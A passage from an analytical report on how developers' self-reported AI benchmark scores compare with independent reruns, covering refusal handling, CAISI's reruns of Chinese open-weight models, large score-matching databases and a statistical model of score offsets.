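The choice changes the score on the tacit knowledge test by almost 27 points for the same set of answers. OpenAI attributes very large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to its safety training, because Astra refuses more often than earlier models.

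The treatment of refusals can reverse the sign of an offset. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra on what appears to be the same virology test and got 57.8%, leaving out refusals. OpenAI's offset is −2.0 points with its raw score, +5.3 with its adjusted score and +2.4 with refusals left out of both organizations' scores. Only the last comparison treats refusals the same way for both, and its offset is small enough to be chance.

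Some outside scores come from rival developers. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions. For two other tests, the scores it lists under Fable's name come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. On a health test, it let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused, so that score comes from two models combined. A reader who took these scores from the table without reading the footnotes would attribute them to the wrong system.

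### What privileged access changes

Some evaluators can avoid the problem because developers give them versions that aren't on sale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that were not commercially available, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. SecureBio had access to Astra with the production classifiers switched off, and to a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI trained not to refuse.

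With this kind of access, independent evaluators can rerun a benchmark on an unrestricted model and use the developer's reported score and their own as an anchor pair. The offset between the two applies only to other scores for unrestricted models, so evaluators can't use it to predict what a customer would measure. They also can't check the developer's estimate of what the model could do without its safeguards by rerunning the benchmark on the public version.

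The label "unrestricted" can mislead, because a helpful-only version has had different training and may differ in more than its willingness to answer. On one protein test, OpenAI's helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test of predicting how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. OpenAI compares the better of the two scores with its danger threshold, which is sensible for a safety assessment but means that the analyst gets scores from different versions on different tests.

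Evaluators with privileged access also work under limits. AISI had little time to study how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and it could not complete the agentic tests. A summary on AISI's blog also reports that raising the usual caps on computation changes how capable agents appear to be. OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit from one cyber test, although it thinks this had little effect. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit on turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

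### Deciding whether a pair is an anchor

An analyst can screen a pair of scores with five questions, preferably before calculating the offset, so that its size doesn't influence the answers.

1. **Did the developer and the outsider each run the test?** OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 matches ARC Prize's own run, so it can't serve as a separate measurement.
2. **Did both test the same version, with the same restrictions?** A shared name isn't enough, as o3 shows. The analyst needs a dated version and has to know which safeguards were on.
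3. **Did both use the same questions?** Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so scores from before and after it don't belong together.
4. **Does a point mean the same thing on both sides?** Refusals, missing answers and voting over several attempts all affect this, and so does the grader. OpenAI changed the grading of one public cyber benchmark because it found the original unreliable.
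5. **Did the model get similar reasoning effort and limits?** OpenAI's launch table gives the highest score at any effort level, so an outsider's run at the default level may not match it.

Sometimes the score helps answer the third question. The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public. OpenAI's 97.6% for Astra is 40 out of 41, and no whole number out of 43 gives that percentage. The score must exclude two problems, presumably the public ones, as Epoch AI's standard scores do.

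The analyst should also save a dated copy of the reported score. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34). An offset calculated from the first figure would be almost ten points higher than one from the second.

A "no" to any of the first three questions rules the pair out, unless the analyst can rescore both sides on the benchmark questions they share. The analyst may be able to fix a "no" to the fourth or fifth, for example by leaving out refusals on both sides or choosing a run at the same effort level. The prompt and the scaffold can differ, because the offset is supposed to capture those differences. The answer to the last two questions is often "unknown", and such pairs belong in a separate group so that the analyst can check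 whether the average offset depends on them.

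## US government reruns of Chinese open-weight models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, downloads leading Chinese open-weight models and reruns benchmarks on its own servers. This removes most of the doubt about model versions that undermines the o3 comparison, and it prevents faults at hosting companies from affecting the scores.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The assessment draws on both Z.ai's reported results and CAISI's own tests. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* lists 19 reported scores and CAISI published nine capability scores, but only GPQA Diamond appears in both sets. CAISI also reran the AIME 2026 mathematics exam, on which Z.ai reported 99.2%, but didn't publish its own score.

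CAISI's reports on two other models add five pairs of developer-reported and rerun scores. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Across the three models, six of CAISI's 26 capability scores have a developer-reported counterpart.

| Model | Benchmark | Reported | CAISI's rerun | Offset | Known differences in setup |
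|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | GPQA Diamond | 91.2 | 91.4 | −0.2 | Few: CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 90.4 | −0.3 | Few: CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 73.6 | +7.0 | CAISI used a generic agent and a token budget |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA Diamond | 84.5 | 83.8 | +0.7 | Moonshot allowed 96,000 thinking tokens; CAISI's limit is unknown |
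| Kimi K2 Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 84.6 | 89.3 | −4.7 | Unknown |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 56.2 | +15.1 | Moonshot used its own scaffold and averaged five runs |

The reported scores come from the developers' model cards, the documentation they publish with the weights. The cards used are *GLM 5.2 FP8*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* and, for GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's card. DeepSeek's SWE-bench Verified score comes from SemiAnalysis, which copies DeepSeek's card. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro come from its July report, which gives them to one decimal place.

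### Close agreement on GPQA Diamond

The three GPQA Diamond offsets are all smaller than one point. CAISI's scores correspond to 181, 179 and 166 correct answers out of 198, so each probably comes from a single run. If random error divides between the choice of questions and the sampling of answers as it did for GPT-5, a single run of GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro has a run-to-run error of about one point. Either model's developer-reported and CAISI scores would therefore be compatible with a true offset of two points in either direction.

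CAISI's procedure also made close agreement more likely for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. CAISI used GPQA Diamond to check that it had set up both models correctly, and took reproducing the developer's score as evidence that it had. If its first score had been five points too low, it would presumably have looked for an error and run the test again. This is sensible, but it pulls the offset towards zero, and CAISI doesn't say how close a match had to be. These two pairs are therefore good evidence that the developers' scores are achievable, but weaker evidence of what an evaluator would get without knowing the target.

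CAISI ran the compressed FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in eight bits, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. The match on GPQA Diamond suggests that the compression had little effect on accuracy.

On mathematics, CAISI went further and used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*, which reproduces the notes to Z.ai's results, gives the same prompt for AIME and two other mathematics tests. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. An evaluator that used one plain prompt for every model could therefore have found a large positive offset on AIME, where CAISI reports a match.

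### Token budgets on SWE-bench Verified

CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it suggests the system prompt, scaffold and token budget as likely reasons. In 2026 it used ReAct, a simple agent loop that comes with the Inspect library, and capped each attempt at 500,000 weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

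Total input includes the conversation history that the agent resends at every step. If uncached input is the same as unique input, a run that reached both of Epoch AI's limits (two million uncached and 20 million cached tokens) would use between 0.9 million weighted tokens, if the uncached tokens were all input, and 2.4 million, if they were all output. Epoch AI's limits therefore allow roughly two to five times as many weighted tokens as CAISI's budget. The difference only affects attempts that would have used more than 500,000 weighted tokens, and CAISI doesn't report how many there were.

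CAISI and the developer may also have used different problems. CAISI's version has 489 problems, and the standard errors it reports for most models are consistent with that number. For V4 Pro, it reports a standard error of 2.8 points, which is consistent with a run on about 250 problems. If CAISI tested V4 Pro on only about half the problems, and that half was unusually hard, this could explain some of the seven-point offset, but probably not all of it, because the offset is 2.5 times the standard error.

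Kimi K2 Thinking's offset is twice as large, at 15.1 points. Moonshot adapted its scaffold from SWE-agent, limiting how much text the command-line and editing tools could return and rewriting the system prompt to suit the task. Epoch AI shifted this model's score by about as much by changing only the scaffold. The scaffold could therefore explain the whole offset, but nobody has run Moonshot's scaffold with CAISI's budget.

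Of the three developers, only DeepSeek has earlier offsets against CAISI that can be tested on a newer model. In CAISI's 2025 table, the original R1 scores 72.6% on GPQA Diamond, an offset of −1.1 points, and the May 2025 version scores 44.6% on SWE-bench Verified, an offset of +13.0. Applying these offsets to V4 Pro increases the error on GPQA Diamond from 0.3 points to 0.8 and reduces it on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0 to 6.0. Both changes are too small to justify adopting or rejecting the correction.

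### When two outsiders disagree

For some of these models, a second outside evaluator has run the same test. The reported score cancels when one offset is subtracted from the other:

offset against A − offset against B = B's rerun − A's rerun

Any disagreement therefore comes from the two evaluators and says nothing about the developer.

| Model and benchmark | Offset against CAISI | Second evaluator's score | Offset against second evaluator |
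|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA Diamond | −1.1 | 71.7 (Epoch AI) | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA Diamond | +0.7 | 83.8 (Artificial Analysis) | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | −0.3 | 88.8 (probably Artificial Analysis) | +1.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, MMLU-Pro | −4.7 | 84.8 (Artificial Analysis) | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | +7.0 | 77.4 (Vals AI, second-hand) | +3.2 |
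| DeepSeek R1, May 2025, SWE-bench Verified | +13.0 | 33 (Epoch AI, older setup) | +24.6 |

Artificial Analysis (2025) lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro among the tests it ran on Kimi K2 Thinking, and Design for Online's *MoonshotAI* (2026) republishes the scores. The 88.8% for V4 Pro is less certain because it comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort)*, a web page that doesn't name its source.

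On GPQA Diamond the evaluators' scores differ by at most 1.6 points, which chance could explain. On the other two tests they differ by 3.8 to 11.6 points. An analyst who used CAISI as the reference would conclude that DeepSeek's SWE-bench Verified score for V4 Pro is seven points too high for an outsider's setup, while one who used Vals AI would put the excess at half that. Vals AI ran the model through DeepSeek's own service at maximum reasoning effort, according to its *DeepSeek V4*. CAISI also used maximum effort, so the disagreement probably comes from the agent, the budget or the selection of problems. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) reports a much higher score of 96.4%, but it tested a new version released in August, so that score can't be paired with DeepSeek's from April.

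The oddest result is on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost five points higher in CAISI's run than in that of its developer, Moonshot. Artificial Analysis's score is within 0.2 points of Moonshot's, so CAISI's setup probably caused the gap. GPT-5's scores fit this explanation, with 89.8% in CAISI's run and a public score of 87.1% quoted in Moonshot's model card. Adding 4.7 points to Moonshot's next MMLU-Pro score would therefore be a reasonable way to predict CAISI's result, but not other evaluators' results.

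### Eight months behind the frontier

The best-known result in CAISI's V4 Pro report is its estimate that the model trails the leading US models by about eight months and performs about as well as GPT-5. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Most of the six-month difference comes from which tests each side chose, so the eight-month estimate is not an offset, and the difference is not a measure of inflation in DeepSeek's scores.

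CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model i an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, then puts abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro gets 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 gets 999, so Opus 4.6's odds of success are about 3.1 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time. To express such gaps in months, CAISI plots ability against release date and fits a trend line to each country's frontier models.

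The scores behind these abilities show where V4 Pro lags. CAISI produced all the scores below, so differences between its setup and DeepSeek's don't affect the comparison.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91 | 90 | +1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79 | 74 | +5 |
| FrontierScience | 72 | 74 | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92 | 97 | −5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95 | 96 | −1 |
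| SMT 2025 | 94 | 96 | −2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46 | 32 | +14 |
| PortBench | 60 | 44 | +16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 63 | 46 | +17 |

The last three rows are tests that DeepSeek didn't report. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of hacking challenges, PortBench involves translating command-line programs into another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 is the successor to ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4.8 points across all nine tests. Without these three, V4 Pro leads by 0.7 points, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim of parity.

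Weighting also affects the average lead. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one test each in this table, so each of those tests counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Weighting the areas equally raises Opus 4.6's average lead from 4.8 points to 7.7. CAISI's fitted abilities also use older tests and aren't simple averages, but they depend on the mix of tests in the same way. Each model gets a single ability estimate, even if it is strong in mathematics and weak in cybersecurity.

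Using the lag to correct reported scores can make them less accurate. Suppose an analyst accepts that V4 Pro is at GPT-5's level and replaces its reported 90.1% on GPQA Diamond with CAISI's score for GPT-5, 86.9%. The replacement is 3.5 points below CAISI's rerun of V4 Pro, while the reported score was only 0.3 points off. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's 2025 score for GPT-5 is 63.0%, and the same replacement would be off by 10.6 points instead of 7.0. V4 Pro can match GPT-5 overall and still beat it on both tests because it does worse on others.

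The GLM-5.2 assessment contains a similar disagreement. Z.ai claims that the model's coding ability lies between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6 at 60%. Z.ai never reported a PortBench score, so this result can cast doubt on its general claim about coding but can't be used to correct any of its figures.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

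CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or its hidden tests sound. But because the tasks are private, developers can't have trained on them, which is a real concern with SWE-bench Verified. CAISI also states that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them by their results. Even so, a set chosen in advance can still favour the skills that US companies emphasise. For the July results on GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a test of writing software exploits, so the lags in the two reports aren't strictly comparable.

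The other objection concerns who runs the tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In CAISI's September 2025 announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that "American AI dominates". In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. It points out that the gap between the two countries widens in CAISI's results but stays roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index. The two organisations use different sets of tests, so the disagreement doesn't show that either scored a model wrongly.

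The paired scores show little sign that CAISI marks Chinese models down. Its GPQA Diamond scores were slightly higher than two of the three reported scores, and it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that raised the model's mathematics results. Its SWE-bench Verified scores are low for American models too, and its score for GPT-5 is 11.9 points below OpenAI's. CAISI has also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. If CAISI's position does affect the results, it more plausibly does so through the choice and weighting of tests than through the scoring.

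Anyone with enough hardware can check CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, V4 Pro or Kimi K2 Thinking by downloading the open weights and running the public benchmarks with the same agent and budget. The downloaded files stay the same, whereas a company can change a model behind a commercial interface. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, so the hardware to run it is expensive, but a university or a rival government could afford it.

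The eight-month lag is harder to check because it also depends on the American scores. In the July assessment, CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some of their safeguards switched off, a configuration the public can't use. An outsider could rerun the Chinese models on every public test, but would need the developers' permission to rerun the American models in that configuration and CAISI's permission to use PortBench.

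## Two large collections of paired scores

Most of the offsets so far come from sets of pairs small enough to check one by one. Two projects from 2026 used software to search thousands of published results. One found that developers' scores are 5.0 points higher than independent scores on average, about seven times the average offset in Epoch AI's eight-developer comparison. The other found that a developer and an outsider rarely publish scores for the same model and test.

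### How Donahue matched the scores

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) set out to measure the gap between US and Chinese AI. The project was part of SPAR, a research fellowship on AI safety and governance. Because many published scores come from developers, Donahue also measured how far those scores exceed independent ones.

SPAR's *How We Built This* describes matching 7,699 scores from three sources. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 from its own tests. LLM Stats, which collects developers' figures, supplied 2,315, and Epoch AI's database supplied 353. The scores yielded only 194 usable pairs, on 15 benchmarks, because the sources seldom cover the same model on the same test.

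The sources also use different names for the same model, so a language model did the matching:

1. It groups the names of developers, so that "Google DeepMind" and "Alphabet" both become "Google".
2. For each developer, it reads all the model names from all three sources at once, groups the names that seem to mean the same model, and gives each match a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. If the confidence is below 0.85, it repeats the task three times at increasing temperatures. The software accepts the match if all three answers agree. Otherwise it rejects the match or flags it for a person to review.

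Benchmark names go through the same steps, which should keep AIME 2024 apart from AIME 2025. Repeating the task catches matches that depend on luck, but not mistakes that the language model makes every time. The project used only one verifier model, Gemini 3 Flash, and lists this as a limitation.

Each pair then gets a grade. A gold pair has the same model, benchmark version and setup on both sides. In a silver pair, one of these is uncertain, and in a bronze pair, the setups are known to differ. The software discards pairs whose models or benchmarks differ. It also sets aside any pair whose offset is more than three standard deviations from the average for its benchmark, to stop data-entry errors from distorting the results.

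The software compares setups using published settings where they exist and the language model's judgement where they don't. Developers seldom publish their settings, so many gold grades may depend on that judgement.

### What the five-point average can predict

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), the project's main page, gives an average offset of +5.0 points with a 95% confidence interval from 3.51 to 6.55. The interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the average. But calibration requires the offset of one new model, and single offsets vary much more than their average. One can estimate how much by working backwards from the interval:

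standard error of the average = (6.55 − 3.51) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.78

standard deviation of the offsets = 0.78 × √194 ≈ 11

If offsets followed a bell curve, about 95% of new ones would fall between −16 and +26 points. More pairs would narrow the interval for the average but would hardly change this range, because it comes from real differences between pairs.

Subtracting 5.0 points from the scores in earlier sections raises the average miss for the eight developers on GPQA Diamond from 1.4 points to 4.3. For the five models with recent Epoch AI reruns on SWE-bench Verified, it lowers the average miss from 3.6 points to 2.7. The same correction is therefore too large for GPQA Diamond but roughly right for SWE-bench Verified.

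Even the interval for the average may be too narrow. The 194 pairs include about 13 per benchmark, and pairs on the same benchmark probably have similar offsets, for example because the evaluator uses one prompt for all of them. If the published interval treats every pair as independent but the correlation between such offsets is 0.2, the true variance of the average is 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.4 times as large, and the interval widens to between 2.2 and 7.8 points.

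The main page also charts the average offset for each developer, which is the quantity calibration needs. But with a standard deviation of 11 points, the average for a developer with 13 pairs would be uncertain by about six points in either direction. These averages also pool all of a developer's models, so they can't show whether its offset changed from one release to the next.

### US and Chinese developers

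The project found no significant difference between the offsets of US and Chinese developers, but its pages give two different p-values. The main page gives 0.29 without naming a test. Donahue's description of the project gives 0.13 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the offsets instead of their averages. The p-values may differ because they come from different tests, or because the data changed between versions, since one page counts 447 models and 291 benchmarks and the other 449 and 350.

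Neither p-value is close to significance, but this doesn't show that the two groups have equal offsets. If half the pairs came from each country, the groups' average offsets would have to differ by about three points to be significant, and by more if the split were uneven. The result is evidence against a very large difference, but it can't rule out a two-point difference, which would exceed most of the offsets on GPQA Diamond.

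The project's explanation of its estimates of the US lead, which range from 1.4% to 6.8%, also doesn't fit this finding. Donahue attributes the lowest estimate to using only third-party scores, which removes developers' inflation. But if both countries' developers inflate their scores equally, the inflation mostly cancels in a comparison. The highest estimate comes from Artificial Analysis's index, which also uses independent tests. The choice and weighting of tests more likely explains the differences between the estimates, as it did CAISI's eight-month lag.

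### Why the average could be so high

SPAR illustrates a matched pair with the GPQA Diamond scores of MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. In the caption, SPAR describes this 0.2-point offset as typical of the average bias, but the average bias is 25 times larger.

The caption may be a mistake. But the main page describes the offsets as skewed to the right, so most may be small, with a minority of very large ones raising the average. Suppose the small offsets average 0.7 points, as in Epoch AI's comparison, and the large ones average 15 points, about the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's offset on SWE-bench Verified. Then 58 of the 194 pairs (30%) would need to have large offsets for the overall average to be 5.0 points. If the large offsets averaged 23 points, like GPT-5.1's in the run that probably used no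 reasoning, 38 pairs would be enough.

Mismatched reasoning settings could easily produce such pairs. Artificial Analysis tests many models at several levels of reasoning effort. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), which uses Artificial Analysis data, lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at four or more levels each. Developers usually report the score from their best setting, often under the model's plain name. Pairing that score with a low-effort rerun would produce an offset like GPT-5.1's. The project's own audit found 27 problems with its method, and a bias towards reasoning variants is among the most serious. This bias would raise the average if it affected the reported scores and lower it if it affected the reruns.

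Bronze pairs could have a similar effect, because a developer's own scaffold or tools often raise its score. It is unclear whether the 5.0-point average includes them. The project calls its 194 pairs "verified", and according to one caption, verified pairs passed all three checks, which should exclude bronze. But the written procedure discards only pairs with different models or benchmarks. A separate average for gold pairs would show how much the different setups matter.

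The audit also criticises the outlier threshold as arbitrary. A further problem is that the rule can't work on a benchmark with few pairs, because a very large offset also raises the standard deviation used to judge it. Among n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their mean, which is 2.8 for ten values. If nine pairs have an offset of one point and a data-entry error gives the tenth an offset of 60, the three-standard-deviation rule keeps the faulty pair and the average offset becomes 6.9 points. The 15 benchmarks average 13 pairs each, so some may well have ten or fewer.

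Another serious problem in the audit is that the software uses rules of thumb to put scores on a common scale. A score recorded as 0.8 might mean 0.8% or 80%, and a wrong guess about either score in a pair would create a huge offset in one direction or the other.

The Epoch AI data could have pulled the average offset down. Of its 353 scores, 177 came from developers and 176 from outside evaluations. If the software treated a developer's score as a rerun and paired it with the same figure from LLM Stats, the offset would be zero. The project counts the two kinds of score separately, so it may have avoided this error. Even if it didn't, the error can't explain a high average.

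Some of the difference from Epoch AI's result is probably real. The project covers 15 benchmarks and a wide range of models, whereas Epoch AI compared only each developer's best model on a single test. Developers may also choose prompts that suit their models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It ran the models with many plausible prompts and found that most developers had reported scores above the median across those prompts. This need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development.

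If plausible prompts change a model's score with a standard deviation of two points, choosing the best of ten would add roughly three points to the average prompt's score. This offset would apply to the next model only if the developer tried about as many prompts and the model were equally sensitive to them.

### How scarce anchors are

The second collection is Evaluation Cards, the database in which Reuel and colleagues found only 180 anchors among 49,865 model-benchmark pairings. The two collections aren't independent, because Evaluation Cards also includes results from Artificial Analysis and LLM Stats.

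In 98.2% of pairings, the scores come from only one party, and most of these scores come from outsiders rather than developers, so the figure is not the share of developers' scores that nobody has checked. For MMLU-Pro, the database has 401 models, of which 383 have only third-party scores, six have only a developer's score and 12 have both. Outsiders have therefore rerun 12 of the 18 models with a developer's score, or two-thirds.

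Few benchmarks can be that well covered. In November 2026, Reuel and colleagues' live site listed 8% of its results as coming from developers. If the share was similar in June, about 4,000 of the 49,865 pairings had a developer's score, and 180 of those, or about 4.5%, also had a rerun. The estimate is rough because the site counts results by split and metric as well as by model and benchmark.

Errors in matching names could hide some anchors and create false ones. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names and found that their software identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. If these errors are independent, about 66% of results have all three right. When the software treats two names for the same benchmark as different benchmarks, a pairing with two scores looks like two pairings with one score each. The true number of anchors could therefore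 be well above 180, but even ten times as many would be less than 4% of all pairings.

### Two rates of disagreement

Reuel and colleagues also report how often different parties' scores for the same model disagree by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. They give two rates, 7.2% and 51.9%, which differ because they have different denominators.

| Rate | Cases that disagree | Out of |
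|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | About 65 pairings | About 900 pairings with more than one party |
| 51.9% | 94 metric groups | 181 metric groups scored by more than one organisation |

A metric group is one model's results on one benchmark by one measure, such as accuracy. There were only 181 groups to compare, so at most 181 of the 900 pairings had two comparable scores. The other 700 or so presumably count as agreeing in the 7.2%, although they had no pair of comparable scores. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unusual sample. The live site gives a cross-party rate of 21%, so the rate depends on which results the database holds at the time.

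Neither rate measures how much developers inflate their scores, because a disagreement can go in either direction and may be between two outside evaluators. For example, Hugging Face lists a Llama 3.2 model at 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact, another outside evaluator, lists it at 61.8%. LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while Artificial Analysis lists it at 98.9%. Treating the LLM Stats figure as OpenAI's reported score would produce an offset of −14.2 points. A developer has little reason to publish a score so far below what outsiders get, so the cause is more likely a different setting or a copying error.

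The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. AIME has 30 questions a year, so a difference of two answers is 6.7 points and counts as a disagreement. If a model gets 80% right and its run-to-run error is proportionally as large as GPT-5's was on GPQA Diamond, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5.5 points, and would often exceed the threshold by chance alone. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a four-point difference at a score of 85% is more than eight standard errors, yet it counts as agreement.

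### Missing settings

The developers' entries for the 180 anchors contain none of the basic settings. Across the whole June database, Reuel and colleagues found no temperature for 93.9% of results and no limit on output length for 95.6%. For agentic tests, where the setup matters most, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

Some developers publish their settings, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2 Thinking, so an entry may lack them because someone copied the score from a table and left out the notes. Checking the original announcements could recover some of the missing information.

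The host, meaning the service that ran the model, is missing even more often. Batzner and colleagues, whose repository supplies the results for Evaluation Cards, found that 98% of entries don't identify it. This makes it hard to find hosting faults like those that lowered some open-weight models' scores in Epoch AI's tests.

By November, the share of results with at least one undisclosed setting had fallen from 96.5% to 78% on the live site. Developers may have started to report more settings, but the database also grew a great deal, so the drop could come from new sources with better records.

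### Which models get rerun

Anchors may not resemble the models nobody has rerun, partly because evaluators concentrate on a few companies. Batzner and colleagues found that five mostly American companies built 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems in their repository. A large laboratory may have enough anchors to calculate its own average, but a small one has to use an average from companies with very different resources and habits.

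The choice of benchmarks is just as uneven. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, of which Artificial Analysis runs only 13. Those 13 are popular and account for 33.8% of the reported scores. Adding Artificial Analysis's scores for the same models raises their share to 44.1%, which implies roughly 1,000 extra scores. That would be about five times as many pairs as in either of the other collections, though all on the same 13 benchmarks and with settings that may differ. Lin and Lin used the scores to study rankings and did not calculate offsets.

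Developers often use different setups for the same benchmark. In one check, Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks because their scores came from conflicting protocols. On such a benchmark, two developers' offsets against the same evaluator could differ because only one developer used tools or several attempts.

Reruns are also scarcest for agentic benchmarks, where offsets tend to be largest. Reuel and colleagues found that 15.1% of agentic results came only from developers, compared with 0.8% of safety results. An average offset taken mostly from simple question-and-answer tests will therefore probably be too small for an agentic benchmark.

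Developers influence the sample too, because they decide which results to publish. Lin and Lin simulated the effect on rankings with 30 model configurations from BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks. They hid three-quarters of the scores and used the rest to predict how the models would rank on other tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.17 when scores were hidden at random, but only 0.11 when high scores were more likely to be kept. Selective publication would also affect offsets, because a developer's best results tend to be those that benefited from luck, and reruns would tend to score lower.

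The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because outsiders may choose to rerun a model whose reported score looks suspicious. Anchors would then have larger offsets than other models. We can't tell from the anchors alone which effect is stronger. Suppose a developer's leading models have an offset of one point and its small models have an offset of six. If four-fifths of its anchors are leading models, the average offset is two points, and subtracting it leaves a small model's score four points too high.

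An evaluator could avoid this bias by rerunning a random sample of the developer-reported scores that nobody has checked. If the offsets for these scores vary as much as those in Donahue's collection, 50 reruns would estimate the average offset to within about three points.

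## Adjusting a score that nobody has rerun

An average offset describes a group of models, but a correction has to be accurate for one model outside that group. If offsets differ consistently between developers, the average offset of a developer's own anchors is a good guide to its next model. If most of the variation is between individual models, that average mostly reflects peculiarities of the anchors, and subtracting it adds noise.

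### The parts of an offset

The earlier breakdown of an offset combined a developer's usual difference, a difference peculiar to one model and run-to-run error. Separating what all developers share from what is specific to one gives four parts, for a given benchmark and outside evaluator:

offset = μ + developer effect + drift + sampling error

Here μ is the average offset across all developers, and the developer effect is the lasting gap between one developer's usual offset and μ. Drift covers the differences between that developer's models. The developer effect, drift and sampling error each average zero, so their variances (average squared sizes, in squared points) describe how large they tend to be. We write these variances as τ² for the developer effect, ω² for drift and σ² for sampling error.

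The ten offsets against Vals AI on GPQA Diamond are the most useful data for separating these parts, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have three or four. The variance of the offsets around each company's average is about 1.9, which estimates ω² + σ². The company averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 3.5 points. Some of the difference between them comes from the variation within companies, and allowing for that leaves a τ² of about 2.0.

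That estimate is weak. Averages this far apart would turn up about 6% of the time even if developers didn't differ, and Anthropic's high average may come from mismatched thinking settings.

| Part | Variance | Evidence on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Common average, μ | None (a fixed number) | +1.1 for six developers against Epoch AI, +1.5 for ten models against Vals AI |
| Developer effect | τ² | About 2.0 against Vals AI |
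| Drift | ω² | With sampling error: 1.9 against Vals AI; for Anthropic against Epoch AI, 2.6 without Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.6 with it |
| Sampling error | σ² | For a model like GPT-5, from 0.2 (16 runs on each side) to 3.7 (one run on each side) |

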